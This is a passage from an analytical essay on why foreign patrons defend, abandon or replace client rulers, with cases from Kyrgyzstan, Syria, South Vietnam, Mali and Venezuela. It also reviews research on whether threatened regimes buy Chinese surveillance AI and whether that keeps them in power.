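What counts is therefore b − s, the patron's loss if somebody else took over, rather than b alone.

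Suppose a base is worth 100 to the patron under the present ruler, and defending him costs 20 and raises his chance of survival by 50 percentage points. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier example.

| What the successor would do | Value to the patron (s) | Expected gain from defending the ruler | Patron's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the base | 0 | 0.5 × (100 − 0) = 50 | Defend him |
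| Keep it on slightly worse terms | 80 | 0.5 × (100 − 80) = 10 | Abandon him |
| Offer better terms | 120 | 0.5 × (100 − 120) = −10 | Abandon him or help to replace him |

The base is worth the same under the present ruler in every row, but he is safe in only one. With these numbers, the patron will defend him only if the successor is worth less than 60 to it. If the successor is worth 120, the patron would gain 20 by replacing the ruler, so it has a motive to remove him if doing so would cost less than 20.

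Reputation can make the promise more credible. If abandoning one client would lead others to leave, the patron must count that loss too. In the second row, a loss of more than 10 would change its decision. But other clients may have nowhere better to go, or may tell themselves that their case is different.

A treaty can give a patron more to lose by breaking a promise, and its wording gives some indication of how far the patron means to commit itself. Russia's 2024 pact with North Korea contains a clause on mutual assistance if either is attacked. In their own treaty, Russia and Iran agreed only not to help anyone who attacked the other (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Even the North Korean clause might not help a ruler whose own officers turned on him.

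### Abandonment in Kyrgyzstan and Syria

On 12 June 2010, Kyrgyzstan's interim leader, Roza Otunbayeva, asked Russia for troops to stop violence between ethnic Kyrgyz and Uzbeks in the southern city of Osh. An uprising had overthrown President Kurmanbek Bakiyev two months earlier, and her police and army could not stop the fighting. The Kremlin replied that this was an internal conflict and that it did not see the conditions for taking part. It sent humanitarian aid, and paratroopers to protect its own air base at Kant, in the north. More than 400 people died in the violence in the south.

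Kyrgyzstan belonged to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, the Russian-led alliance that grew out of the treaty Uzbekistan had left in 1999, but the alliance's guarantee covered only attacks from outside. Russia also had little reason to police the city. In the calculation, c was high because Russia might have had to fight both sides, and b − s was small because Otunbayeva's rivals were not threatening to expel it from Kant.

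Otunbayeva stayed in power after the refusal. Voters confirmed her as president in a referendum two weeks later, and she handed over power peacefully in 2011. In this case, the refusal did more harm to the country, and mainly to the people of Osh, than to the ruler.

Russia behaved differently in January 2022, when protests and riots threatened President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan. The same alliance had widened its rules after 2010 to cover internal crises, and it sent about 2,500 mostly Russian troops within a day or so of his request. They guarded important sites while Kazakh forces put down the unrest, and they left within two weeks. Tokayev stayed in power. The operation demanded little of Russia because Kazakh forces did the fighting, and Russia had not yet launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

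Bashar al-Assad needed far more help than that. Russia had saved him once, with an air campaign that began in September 2015. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from north-west Syria. Russian aircraft bombed them in the first days, but the Syrian army lost one city after another, and Assad fled to Moscow as the rebels entered Damascus on 8 December.

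The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Non-Response to US Actions in Venezuela Reveal a Kremlin Balancing Act* (2026) attributes Russia's failure to rescue Assad to both inability and unwillingness. The war in Ukraine had used up the men and equipment a rescue would have needed, and it mattered more to Moscow than any client did. It is hard to know which was decisive. More aircraft might not have saved Assad, because an air force cannot hold a city after ground troops have left it.

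Russia has since rebuilt its military presence under Syria's new government. This fits the second row of the table, but it does not show that Moscow was counting on this outcome in December 2024. Russia had spent years bombing the men who were about to take over and could not have been confident that they would let its forces stay.

Assad's patron did give him asylum. Leaders who lose power irregularly often end up dead or in prison. A promise of asylum is therefore valuable to a ruler even if he doubts the promise of troops, but it doesn't help the soldiers and officials he leaves behind.

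### Replacement in South Vietnam

Ngo Dinh Diem, president of South Vietnam from 1955, depended on the United States for money, weapons and, by 1963, some 16,000 military advisers. The Americans wanted a government that could defeat a communist insurgency. They came to think Diem was losing the war and that his brother and chief adviser, Ngo Dinh Nhu, was making matters worse.

The crisis began in May 1963, when government forces killed Buddhist demonstrators in Hue. In August, forces under Nhu's control raided pagodas across the country. On 24 August the State Department cabled the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, that Diem must have a chance to get rid of Nhu, but that the United States might have to do without Diem if he refused. The department also authorised Lodge to promise the generals American support if the government broke down.

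Diem kept his brother, and in October Washington suspended part of its economic aid and refused to keep paying for Diem's Special Forces unless they came under the army's command. His patron was thus withdrawing support from troops he had kept near him partly to guard against a coup by his own generals. The United States had told the plotters that it would not obstruct a change of government, and Lucien Conein, a CIA officer, stayed in touch with them.

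The generals attacked on 1 November. They seized the commander of the Special Forces, made him order his men to stop fighting, and shot him. Diem telephoned Lodge to ask where the United States stood. Lodge answered that it was half past four in the morning in Washington and that the government there could not possibly have a view. Diem and Nhu surrendered the next day, and officers murdered them in the back of an armoured vehicle.

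Vietnamese officers planned and carried out the coup, and they had their own reasons to want Diem gone. But a patron can replace a ruler without organising a coup. When an army depends on foreign aid, its officers may only need to know that the aid will continue after he is gone. This makes dependence especially dangerous to a ruler whose main enemies are in the military, because the patron he hoped would protect him can also encourage them.

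The Americans had overestimated the successor, General Duong Van Minh. Another general overthrew him after three months, and the government remained unstable as the war worsened. A patron may therefore remove a ruler in the hope of a gain that never comes, so a client can't rely on the patron's good judgment for protection.

### The cost at home

A foreign patron's protection can also create enemies for a ruler at home. In 1964 Iran's parliament gave American military personnel immunity from prosecution in Iranian courts. The cleric Ruhollah Khomeini denounced the law as a national humiliation. This was an effective argument against the Shah, who owed his throne partly to a 1953 coup that American and British intelligence had helped to organise. The Shah sent Khomeini into exile, but Khomeini returned in 1979 to lead the revolution that overthrew him.

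A patron's money may also weaken a ruler more slowly, because a ruler who can pay his soldiers with it has less reason to bargain with the citizens he would otherwise have to tax. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the Shah's fall, because his huge oil revenues also reduced his need to bargain, and Iranians had many other grievances, including repression and inflation.

Foreign backing does not always make a ruler unpopular. In Mali, crowds welcomed the break with France, the former colonial power, and some waved Russian flags. Russia's backing at first helped the junta, at least in the capital. People elsewhere in Mali experienced Russian help differently. United Nations investigators concluded that Malian troops and foreign military personnel killed at least 500 people in the central town of Moura in March 2022. Such help can turn villagers towards the insurgents while the ruler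 is still popular in the capital.

### What Russia has done for the Sahel juntas

General Assimi Goïta has held power in Mali since the coups of 2020 and 2021. Russian fighters have been there since late 2021, and no coup has removed him. President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta had a French patron, but the French troops in Mali did not save him when Goïta and his fellow officers overthrew him. This matches Casey's account of Western patrons, although Goïta's survival alone does not prove that the Russians prevented a coup.

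They have been much less successful against the insurgency. JNIM, a jihadist group affiliated with al-Qaeda, began a fuel blockade of the capital, Bamako, in 2025 and destroyed more than 100 tankers in its first months. The blockade eased and then resumed. allAfrica's *What Russia’s Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Sadio Camara, died during a coordinated offensive by JNIM and Tuareg separatists. He was the junta member most closely associated with bringing in the Russians. In September 2026, jihadists attacked a post on the edge of Bamako and a drone base at Sévaré within 24 hours, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026).

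Russia stayed in Mali, and its Africa Corps has escorted fuel convoys into the capital, reportedly in return for mining concessions and gold-refining deals. The force has about 2,500 men in the country, according to *Russia's Africa Corps Deploys New Drone in Mali as Strikes Increase* (2026), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times. Researchers at the Conflict Insights Group calculated that air and drone strikes in Mali had more than doubled since the offensive in April, and that recorded deaths from them had risen by nearly 150%. PlaneteAfrique's *Mali : de nouveaux aéronefs russes, mais le JNIM progresse* (2026) reported that Goïta handed his army a Russian transport aircraft and six helicopters on 16 November, and that jihadists had made further advances.

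Garofalo (2026), in *Mounting Insurgent Pressure Tests Russia’s Africa Corps Strategy in Mali*, finds no proof that Russia is losing its military position. He thinks its main difficulty is turning firepower into lasting control of territory. France and a United Nations mission of more than 10,000 peacekeepers together had far more soldiers than Russia has in Mali, but they also failed to defeat the insurgents, and the junta sent both away.

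Goïta has less reason to keep the Russians for protection against coups if the insurgents can now threaten the capital. Garofalo also notes that JNIM had earlier made a political overture to the Russian contingent. The group has attacked Russians repeatedly since, so nothing may come of it. But a patron has less reason to fight rebels who can persuade it that it would lose little if they won, and Goïta almost certainly knows what happened in Syria.

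Russia's other clients in the region have had mixed experiences. Its soldiers reportedly helped Niger's ruler survive the mutiny of August 2026. But about 100 Russian paramilitaries hired by Burkina Faso's government left in August 2024 to fight at home after Ukraine invaded the Kursk region. The government had done nothing to cause their departure, which shows that a client can lose its protection because of a distant war.

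### Venezuela under two sets of patrons

Venezuela had one of the closest modern equivalents of Soviet coup protection. After a coup attempt in 2002, President Hugo Chávez lost confidence in his army and intelligence services and came to rely on Cubans, according to Militarnyi's *Cuba Recognized Deaths of 32 of its Soldiers in Venezuela*. Bloomberg Government's *Cubans Are ‘Scared and Nervous’ After US Attack Destroys Morale* (2026) describes the Cuban bodyguards, operatives and analysts as a parallel secret service. In exchange, Venezuela sent Cuba heavily discounted fuel that met about a third of the island's needs. Reuters reported in 2019 that Cuba had also helped reorganise Venezuelan military intelligence to spy on Venezuela's own soldiers.

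Cuban guards were attractive to Nicolás Maduro, who succeeded Chávez in 2013, because they had no local faction to join and no prospect of governing Venezuela themselves. Maduro survived an economic collapse, mass protests and an attempt to start a military uprising in April 2019. The Cubans were probably one reason, along with the money senior officers made under his rule.

Cuba could not protect Maduro from the United States. On 3 January 2026, American forces raided his compound in Caracas, captured him and his wife, and took them to New York to face drug charges. The raid killed 32 Cubans and at least 24 Venezuelan security officers (Garcia Cano, Madhani and Janetsky, 2026, *At least 24 Venezuelan security officers killed in US operation*). Cuba kept its promise, but the kind of help it had promised, though useful against a coup, was nearly useless against a superpower.

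Russia had more suitable weapons but did less. Vladimir Putin and Maduro signed a strategic partnership treaty in May 2025 without disclosing its terms, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin and Maduro Sign Strategic Partnership Treaty in Moscow* (2025). As American pressure grew that autumn, Maduro reportedly wrote to Putin and also asked China and Iran for missiles, radars and drones, according to the Atlantic Council, which cites the *Washington Post*. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, denied that Venezuela had requested military aid. He said the treaty involved no duty of mutual defence, according to Khomenko's *Russia Says It Has No Plans to Send Troops or Weapons*.

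Russia and China condemned the raid that captured Maduro, but Michigan Public's *U.S. strikes in Venezuela trigger regional and global alarm* (2026) noted that Moscow had stopped short of challenging the United States more forcefully. The Institute for the Study of War thinks that Russia could not have intervened because of the war in Ukraine, and that it also wanted to stay on good terms with Donald Trump to get a better settlement there. Russia abandoned Maduro, whom it valued less than Trump's goodwill, though it broke no written promise that anyone has made public.

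The government Maduro had led remained largely in place, with his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, becoming acting president. Pulzo's *Delcy Rodríguez habló de la captura de Maduro* (2026) reports that she has denied knowing about the operation beforehand, though she would probably have denied it whether or not it was true. As with Amin in Afghanistan, this case might count as survival in a study of regimes, but it would count as removal by a foreign state in a study of leaders.

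Rodríguez then came to terms with the United States, which had seized her predecessor. In August 2026 Trump announced an agreement with her that gave the United States control over a large part of Venezuela's oil wealth, according to a Bloomberg report in La República, *EE.UU. tomará el control de una parte importante de la riqueza petrolera* (2026). In October the United States lifted its sanctions on her brother Jorge, the head of the National Assembly, according to La Nación's *EE.UU. levanta las sanciones contra Jorge Rodríguez* (2026). On 9 November Trump said that the United States was totally in charge of Venezuela and that elections would take place at some point, but he gave no date, according to Mendoza's *Trump Says US Is in Charge of Venezuela* (2026).

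This is close to what David would expect. Rodríguez used the country's oil to appease the foreign power best able to remove her, and that power's tolerance helps her against domestic opponents who want an election. But she had little choice after the raid, so her decision is weak evidence about her priorities.

Rodríguez's position is also insecure. The Rio Times' *US Warns Venezuela Opposition on Oil Deals* (2026) reports that White House officials have warned the opposition leader María Corina Machado not to disturb American oil deals, and that a Pentagon office holds 35% of the largest venture. The warning helps Rodríguez in the short run because it shows that Washington is not simply backing Machado. But the oil deals give Washington a reason to keep Rodríguez only if a successor might not honour them. If Machado convinces the Americans that their contracts would be safe with her, they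 will have less reason to prefer Rodríguez.

### How clients protect themselves

Rulers can guard against abandonment by having more than one patron, but this did not save Maduro or Assad. Maduro had Cuban guards, Russian air defences and a national identity-card system that the Chinese company ZTE helped to build, and Assad had Iran as well as Russia. Both fell when none of their patrons was able and willing to stop the attack. Having several patrons is most useful if their weaknesses differ. Assad's patrons were weakened at the same time in late 2024, because Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally.

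Playing patrons against each other can also provoke them. In February 2009, Bakiyev obtained a Russian promise of about $2 billion in loans and aid and announced that he would close an American air base. A few months later he let the Americans stay under a new name, for more than three times the rent. Russia withheld most of the money, its television channels attacked him, and on 1 April 2010 it imposed duties on fuel exports to Kyrgyzstan. He fell within a week. Rising utility prices and his family's corruption had already made him many enemies, so Russia probably hastened his fall more than it caused it.

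A ruler's best protection against being replaced may be a force that neither the army nor the patron controls. Rulers often create presidential guards or militias outside the regular chain of command, so that officers who attack the palace have to fight their way in. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found in a 2018 study that such counterweights make coup attempts more likely to fail, but that creating a new one raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, since officers can see what it is for. Such a force is also less dependable if the patron pays for it, as Diem's patron did.

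A ruler can also try to control something the patron needs. A base or a mine remains after he loses power, so he is safer if the benefit depends on him personally, for example because he handles the negotiations himself or is the only leader a vital militia will obey.

A ruler can also keep a patron's support by making the alternatives worse. A patron that expects a hostile successor will defend a ruler it dislikes, so the ruler has a reason to jail or exile moderate opponents and leave extremists as the only visible opposition. Hosni Mubarak of Egypt long presented himself to Washington as the alternative to the Muslim Brotherhood, while his police also harassed liberal politicians who might have offered another choice. This worked for almost thirty years, until February 2011, when the Egyptian army, which had received about $1.3 billion a year in American aid, removed him amid mass protests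 and American calls for a transition. Mubarak had spent decades weakening other potential candidates, and the final round of the next presidential election was between a Muslim Brother and Mubarak's last prime minister.

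## Do threatened regimes import surveillance AI, and does it help them?

Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest. Autocracies also become more repressive online after they receive Chinese telecoms equipment. There is much less evidence that this technology keeps rulers in office longer.

Surveillance AI identifies, tracks or monitors people, for example through facial recognition linked to police cameras. It appeals to a ruler who doubts his patron because a camera system stays in place even if the patron's forces leave, as Russian paramilitaries left Burkina Faso to fight at home. The foreign supplier also risks no soldiers by providing it.

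### What governments buy

The best-known product is the "safe city" system. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) lists the usual parts: high-definition cameras, number-plate readers, facial recognition, biometric identity records and a control room that receives the feeds. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) reports that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei had installed such systems in 700 cities across more than 100 countries by 2019. Its smaller rival ZTE had reached 160 cities in 45 countries.

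Governments have kept buying surveillance systems since. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) cites research by Britain's Institute of Development Studies, which found that 11 African countries had spent more than $2 billion on them. Nigeria alone had spent over $470 million. Soft loans typically pay for the Chinese packages, so taxpayers will be repaying the debt for years, whoever is in office. According to the South China Morning Post, the researchers also found that governments often used systems sold for public safety against opponents and activists.

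Many buyers have public-safety reasons, however. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* attributes Kenya's purchases to terrorist attacks and South Africa's to high crime. Uganda's government also cited crime, but opposition leaders say it uses the system against them. A purchase alone is therefore weak evidence of what a ruler fears.

Venezuela's "fatherland card" is easier to interpret. ZTE helped Nicolás Maduro's government create this national identity card by supplying the database servers and developing the mobile payment application. According to Carter and Carter, the card records voting behaviour, party membership, social media use, personal finances and medical histories. The government appears to have used it to steer state benefits to loyalists and watch dissidents. A Venezuelan technical adviser who objected to the project said he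 was assaulted and accused of treason. The card is mainly a database rather than AI, but AI can search the kind of records it stores.

### Purchases in years of unrest

Testing whether threats at home lead governments to buy surveillance AI requires knowing who bought what, and when. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest record of this trade. They started with about 1,300 sources listed in a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance. Software extracted the companies, countries and dates from each source, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described an actual deal.

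The researchers then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the Carnegie report. Because Carnegie might have focused on notorious firms, they did the same for companies on a financial database's list of 2,878 surveillance AI firms. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China accounted for 250 and the United States for 215.

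This method misses sales that nobody announced. It also counts sales to private buyers, because the researchers reason that many of these buyers work for governments. China's lead over other exporters looks much the same when the researchers leave out the United States, whose companies may be more embarrassed than Chinese ones to disclose sales to dictators.

To test whether countries buy Chinese surveillance AI simply because they buy so much else from China, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI deals with trade in 16 categories of goods associated with other advanced technologies, such as robotics, drones and genomics. China was more likely than other exporters to have a surveillance AI customer in a given country, and its advantage was 47 percentage points larger than for the other goods.

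China's surveillance AI also went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, defined as countries with low scores on Polity, a standard scale of democracy. These countries were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, relative to their purchases of other advanced Chinese goods. American exports had no such bias. The difference is modest in absolute terms: autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 Chinese deals each over the whole period, compared with 1.6 for mature democracies.

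The researchers measured unrest with a database that extracts political events from news reports around the world. They compared each country's calmer years with its more turbulent ones, so lasting features such as size or location cannot explain the result. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher (a large but not extraordinary difference), the chance that it imported surveillance AI from China that year rose by 7.3 percentage points. The increase was 9.7 points after they allowed for the country's trend, total trade and GDP.

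That is a large effect, since 2.2 deals in 14 years is only about one every six years, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the 7.3-point estimate runs from just below zero to about 15 points, and the interval around the 9.7-point estimate barely excludes zero.

The result would mean little if these countries had already been increasing their purchases before the unrest. To check, the researchers compared imports two years before unrest with imports one year before, and found no clear difference. Imports also did not stay high in the two years afterwards. This makes an earlier trend less likely, though a single comparison of the years before unrest could miss a slow build-up.

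Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI in turbulent years. Autocracies did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years, but they did import more Chinese arms. Chinese investment and construction did not increase with unrest, so rulers under pressure seem to have wanted tools of coercion rather than Chinese business in general.

It is less clear that threatened regimes specifically wanted Chinese equipment. The estimated effects of unrest on imports of surveillance AI are larger for imports from the United States than for imports from China, but the American estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect.

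### Why the timing matters for omnibalancing

A year of riots is close to the best test of David's theory against Walt's, because the danger at home changes while the foreign enemies stay the same. David's theory explains why a government would buy more facial recognition for its capital when crowds gather, but Walt's doesn't, because the technology does nothing to stop an invading army.

The result is still an imperfect test of omnibalancing. The data are annual, so a contract signed in March counts as a response to riots that October. Large contracts also take months to negotiate. The measure of unrest includes threats, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence, and some of these events pose no danger to a ruler.

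A government that cared only about public safety might also buy cameras after a riot. Mature democracies did not respond this way, which suggests that the type of regime matters, but many of them already had cameras or could buy them from domestic companies. A government can also buy equipment from a Chinese company without aligning with China, so alignment needs separate evidence.

Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest had larger declines in the quality of their elections. They interpret the imports and the decline as parts of the same effort to tighten control, and don't claim that one caused the other. The link is much weaker, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they count only smart-city systems. The link is about as strong for American surveillance AI as for Chinese, though the American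 estimate is less certain, so the buyer's intentions may matter more than the seller's nationality.

### What follows a Huawei project

Carter and Carter studied how governments use Chinese technology. They used AidData, a research project that tracks Chinese development finance. It records 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion in total. Communications equipment made up about 90% of that value. The median project was worth $1.2 million, and many of the smaller ones were training programmes.

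Countries that receive Huawei projects differ from those that do not, so comparing them directly could mislead. Carter and Carter used a synthetic-control method, which estimates what would have happened in the same country without the project.

Suppose an autocracy receives a project in 2010. The researchers compare its internet filtering over at least five earlier years with filtering in autocracies that never received a project, to estimate how closely the country follows their trends. They then use those autocracies' filtering after 2010 to project what the country's level would have been without the project. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual and projected levels.

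They measured repression with ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project, which asks experts to score each country. The table gives their estimates for projects worth at least $1 million. The average autocracy scores 0.94 on filtering and the average democracy −1.28, so an increase of 0.40 is nearly a fifth of the gap.

| Form of digital repression | Effect in autocracies | Effect in democracies | Effect in autocracies after ten years, as a share of the gap with democracies |
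|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking political websites | +0.40 | +0.08 (unclear) | Nearly 25% |
| Shutting down the internet | +0.43 | −0.13 (unclear) | About 35% |
| Monitoring social media | +0.40 | +0.20 (unclear) | Nearly 20% |
| Arresting people for political posts | +0.21 | −0.18 (unclear) | About 11% |

Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect in democracies. The contrast with autocracies is best supported for shutdowns, where the two estimates are far apart. For social media monitoring, the estimate in democracies is half as large as in autocracies, but both are too imprecise to show that they differ. Filtering rose slightly in democracies when the researchers included smaller projects.

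They attribute the contrast to courts, independent media and organised citizens. In Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects, the president quietly set up a unit that compiled confidential personal data. He disbanded it soon after prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020. Elected governments were more likely to shut down the internet and monitor social media after a Huawei project where such safeguards were weak. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) also includes Brazil, a democracy, among its examples of the authoritarian use of facial recognition.

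Experts who see Huawei's logo all over a country might assume that its government has become more repressive. But Carter and Carter did not find the same apparent effect for Chinese aid, Chinese weapons or the general spread of internet access. Freedom House's separate ratings of internet freedom gave similar results.

These findings are only partly about AI, because the study shows what autocracies do after receiving a broad set of digital tools, some of which use AI. A government can shut down the internet without AI by ordering telecoms companies to switch it off, and it can arrest someone for a post that an informer showed to the police.

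### Why do the studies disagree about who buys?

Beraja and colleagues found that regime type predicts who buys surveillance AI from China. Carter and Carter studied Huawei projects and found that autocracies received nearly 70% of the total value, excluding Indonesia, the largest recipient, but that regime type had no clear effect once they accounted for other features of the countries. Larger and poorer countries received more, as did countries that already had Chinese aid. Carter and Carter attribute this to market size and demand for cheap telecoms, since Huawei's equipment can cost up to 30% less than its competitors'.

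| | Beraja and colleagues | Carter and Carter |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Surveillance AI, especially facial recognition | All Huawei projects, mostly communications |
| Sellers | Companies in 36 countries | Huawei |
| Source | Company announcements and press reports | Records of Chinese development finance |
| Period | 2008–2021 | 2000–2017 |
| Does regime type predict purchases from China? | Yes, relative to other advanced goods | No |
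| Does Chinese aid predict them? | No | Yes |

The difference in products probably explains most of this. Almost every government wants a cheaper phone network, but a government that fears its citizens has an extra reason to want facial recognition. Carter and Carter point to this contrast themselves.

Part of the link between Huawei projects and poverty or earlier aid may also come from how AidData chose what to record. Carter and Carter use its database of development finance, which mostly contains countries that need such finance, and their data include very few projects in the Middle East. The Gulf monarchies, which can pay for their own systems, are therefore largely missing. Beraja and colleagues do include them, and they cite a Chinese company's announcement of a deal with Saudi Arabia.

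The different periods the studies cover may also help explain their different results. When Beraja and colleagues used only deals made before 2018, the bias of Chinese exports towards autocracies and weak democracies fell from 22 points to about 17, and the estimate became less certain. They also grouped weak democracies with autocracies, whereas Carter and Carter's study would count some of those countries as democracies.

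The studies are therefore compatible. Fear of unrest seems to influence purchases of surveillance AI, but a Huawei contract alone does not show that a government fears unrest. Nigeria spent the most of the 11 African countries, but it is also the continent's most populous country, so its spending might only reflect its size.

### More repression or longer in office?

A rise in arrests shows that a government is using its tools, but not that the ruler is safer, because the arrests might provoke more opposition than they remove. Carter and Carter leave to future research whether Huawei projects reduce protests, coups or regime collapse.

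A comparison by Beraja and colleagues suggests that importing surveillance AI may help regimes avoid democratizing. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI than the median during periods of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy. Of the 23 that imported less, five did. If the imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The gap may also reflect rulers determined to stay in power, who both bought more surveillance AI and resisted reform in other ways. Like Casey's study of client states, the comparison covers the fate of regimes rather than of individual rulers.

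The rulers whom Carter and Carter name among Huawei's leading recipients fared very differently. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia fled a popular uprising in 2011. Idriss Déby of Chad died in 2021 after visiting troops who were fighting rebels. Joseph Kabila left office in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2019, after a long-delayed election. Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan, Meles Zenawi of Ethiopia and Pierre Nkurunziza of Burundi died of illness in office. Paul Biya of Cameroon won an eighth term in 2025, according to the official results. Huawei's equipment clearly did not guarantee that a ruler would stay in power, but we cannot tell from this list how long these rulers would have lasted without it.

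Zambia is a clear example of a regime that used surveillance technology for repression but still lost power. Under President Edgar Lungu, security forces used Huawei technology to track down journalists and intercept their encrypted messages. News reports said Huawei engineers helped, which the company denied. Zambia also spent more than $250 million on safe-city systems, according to the Institute of Development Studies. Lungu lost the 2021 election by nearly a million votes and handed over power.

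In Uganda, police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who became President Yoweri Museveni's main challenger, and Huawei engineers reportedly helped them operate it. In 2019 the security forces bought a $126 million facial recognition system. Museveni defeated Wine in the official results of the 2021 election. But he had been in power since 1986, so it is hard to say how much the new technology helped him.

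Maduro's identity card probably helped him by making poor Venezuelans wary of losing their benefits, but it did not make him popular. Tally sheets that the opposition collected after the July 2024 election showed him losing heavily, and he stayed in office by claiming victory and arresting protesters. The card did not protect him from the American raid that captured him eighteen months later.

### The evidence from China

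China is the best place to look for an effect because it has the most extensive surveillance system. In an earlier study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja and his colleagues found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is the strongest evidence that surveillance AI can reduce a domestic threat. But Chinese police had trained staff, plentiful data and domestic suppliers, which many importing countries lack.

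Protest has not disappeared in China either, and deleting people's posts does not resolve their grievances over lost wages or land. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor's finding that incidents of dissent have continued to rise. In 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship, and some participants directly criticised the central leadership.

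This does not contradict *AI-tocracy*, because protest might have risen more without the cameras. Most protests over wages and land also do not threaten the national leadership. Still, the evidence makes it hard to accept the view in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) that AI lets authoritarian regimes suppress any protest.

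Even when Chinese-style surveillance works, it may make a ruler more secure while leaving citizens with less privacy and fewer public services. Carter and Carter cite research by the political scientist Xu Xu, which found that digital surveillance lets the Chinese authorities target dissidents and spend less on public goods. A ruler who can identify the few people likely to organise a revolt has less need to satisfy everyone else.

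### Errors in finding opponents

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, explain one reason prediction may disappoint rulers. Any system that flags risky people needs a threshold. If officials set it low, the system catches more real opponents but also flags many harmless people, who may turn against the regime if the police mistreat them. If they set it high, the system misses more real opponents.

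An invented example shows how quickly the errors add up. In a city of one million adults, 100 are organising a revolt. At the low threshold, the system flags 95% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else. At the high threshold, it flags 60% of the organisers and 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Organisers missed | 5 | 40 |
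| Other people flagged | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Organisers as a share of those flagged | 0.9% | 5.7% |

Even at the high threshold, about 94% of the people on the list are innocent. Organisers are so rare that a small error rate among everyone else puts far more innocent people than organisers on the list.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better engineering cannot remove this dilemma. Some trade-off will remain, but better AI can reduce both kinds of error to a level a ruler will tolerate. He can also have investigators check the list before anyone is arrested. And some rulers do not mind frightening innocent people, as long as this does not drive too many of them to protest at once.

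According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, China has alternated between tightening control at sensitive moments and suddenly loosening it. Their main example is the end of strict Covid controls in December 2022, shortly after the protests. The government was also under economic strain, so the protests were probably not the only reason for the reversal.

### Equipment that police cannot use

A government also needs people who can operate what it buys. In 2012 Kenya hired the Chinese company Nanjing Les to supply surveillance cameras for Nairobi for about $3.8 million. Power shortages and trouble with access to buildings delayed the project until April 2014. An audit by Kenya's auditor-general, cited by DFRLab, found that senior staff who travelled to China to learn how to run the system spent the visit inspecting parts. The police could not operate the control room, whose manual was in Chinese.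 Most of the cameras in the central business district stopped working within months.

Huawei later installed a larger system in Nairobi, with 1,800 high-definition cameras and a command centre serving 195 police stations. The system did not prevent the most serious street challenge of William Ruto's presidency. In June 2024 protesters against a tax bill broke into parliament, and Ruto withdrew the bill. He stayed in office, and the police may have used cameras to identify some of the protesters.

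Problems like those in Nairobi may explain why Huawei sends its own staff to help some governments. Carter and Carter cite other research that found several governments struggling to use the tools they imported.

Carrozza and colleagues nevertheless think that ready-made systems could make the most difference in semi-democratic countries. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police informers before it added AI. An aspiring autocrat without such a network can now buy some of its functions. This is plausible, but the first Nairobi system shows that a government can also end up with cameras that don't work. Buying a system helps only if somebody maintains the equipment and acts on the information it collects.

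### Plots inside the regime

Surveillance AI is likely to be less useful against coups. Cameras help police find people at unauthorised gatherings, but military officers have good reasons to meet, and they do so inside barracks and ministries. Some may command the units that run the surveillance. In Niger, General Tchiani commanded the guard of the president he overthrew, so recognising his face near the palace would not have revealed a plot.

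Tapping officers' phones is more promising. The spyware that Ugandan police used against Bobi Wine could also reveal a colonel's contacts. But somebody has to listen to the calls, and a security chief with access to every officer's secrets could use them to remove the ruler. The Soviet Union's clients dealt with this partly by having more than one body watch the army. Software can make each body more effective, but the ruler still has to decide whom to trust.

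Errors are also more dangerous for a ruler when they involve the army. Wrongly arresting a shopkeeper may anger one family, but wrongly dismissing a popular commander may persuade loyal officers that they will be next.

A new government also inherits the old one's equipment. Myanmar's elected government began using Huawei cameras with facial recognition in the capital in December 2020. Less than two months later, the army overthrew the government, took over the cameras, and used them to watch opponents of the coup.

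How much these limits matter depends on what rulers most need to fear. Carter and Carter report that coups and assassinations accounted for about 70% of autocrats' departures between 1960 and 1989, but only 25% between 1990 and 2021. The share they attribute to popular pressure, which includes elections and term limits, rose from 25% to 68%. Surveillance AI therefore seems better suited to the dangers of recent decades than to those David described. But the popular-pressure figures overstate how often crowds bring rulers down, because they count rulers who retired under term limits. In the Sahel, where soldiers have seized power repeatedly since 2020, the greatest danger to a ruler may still come from his own army.

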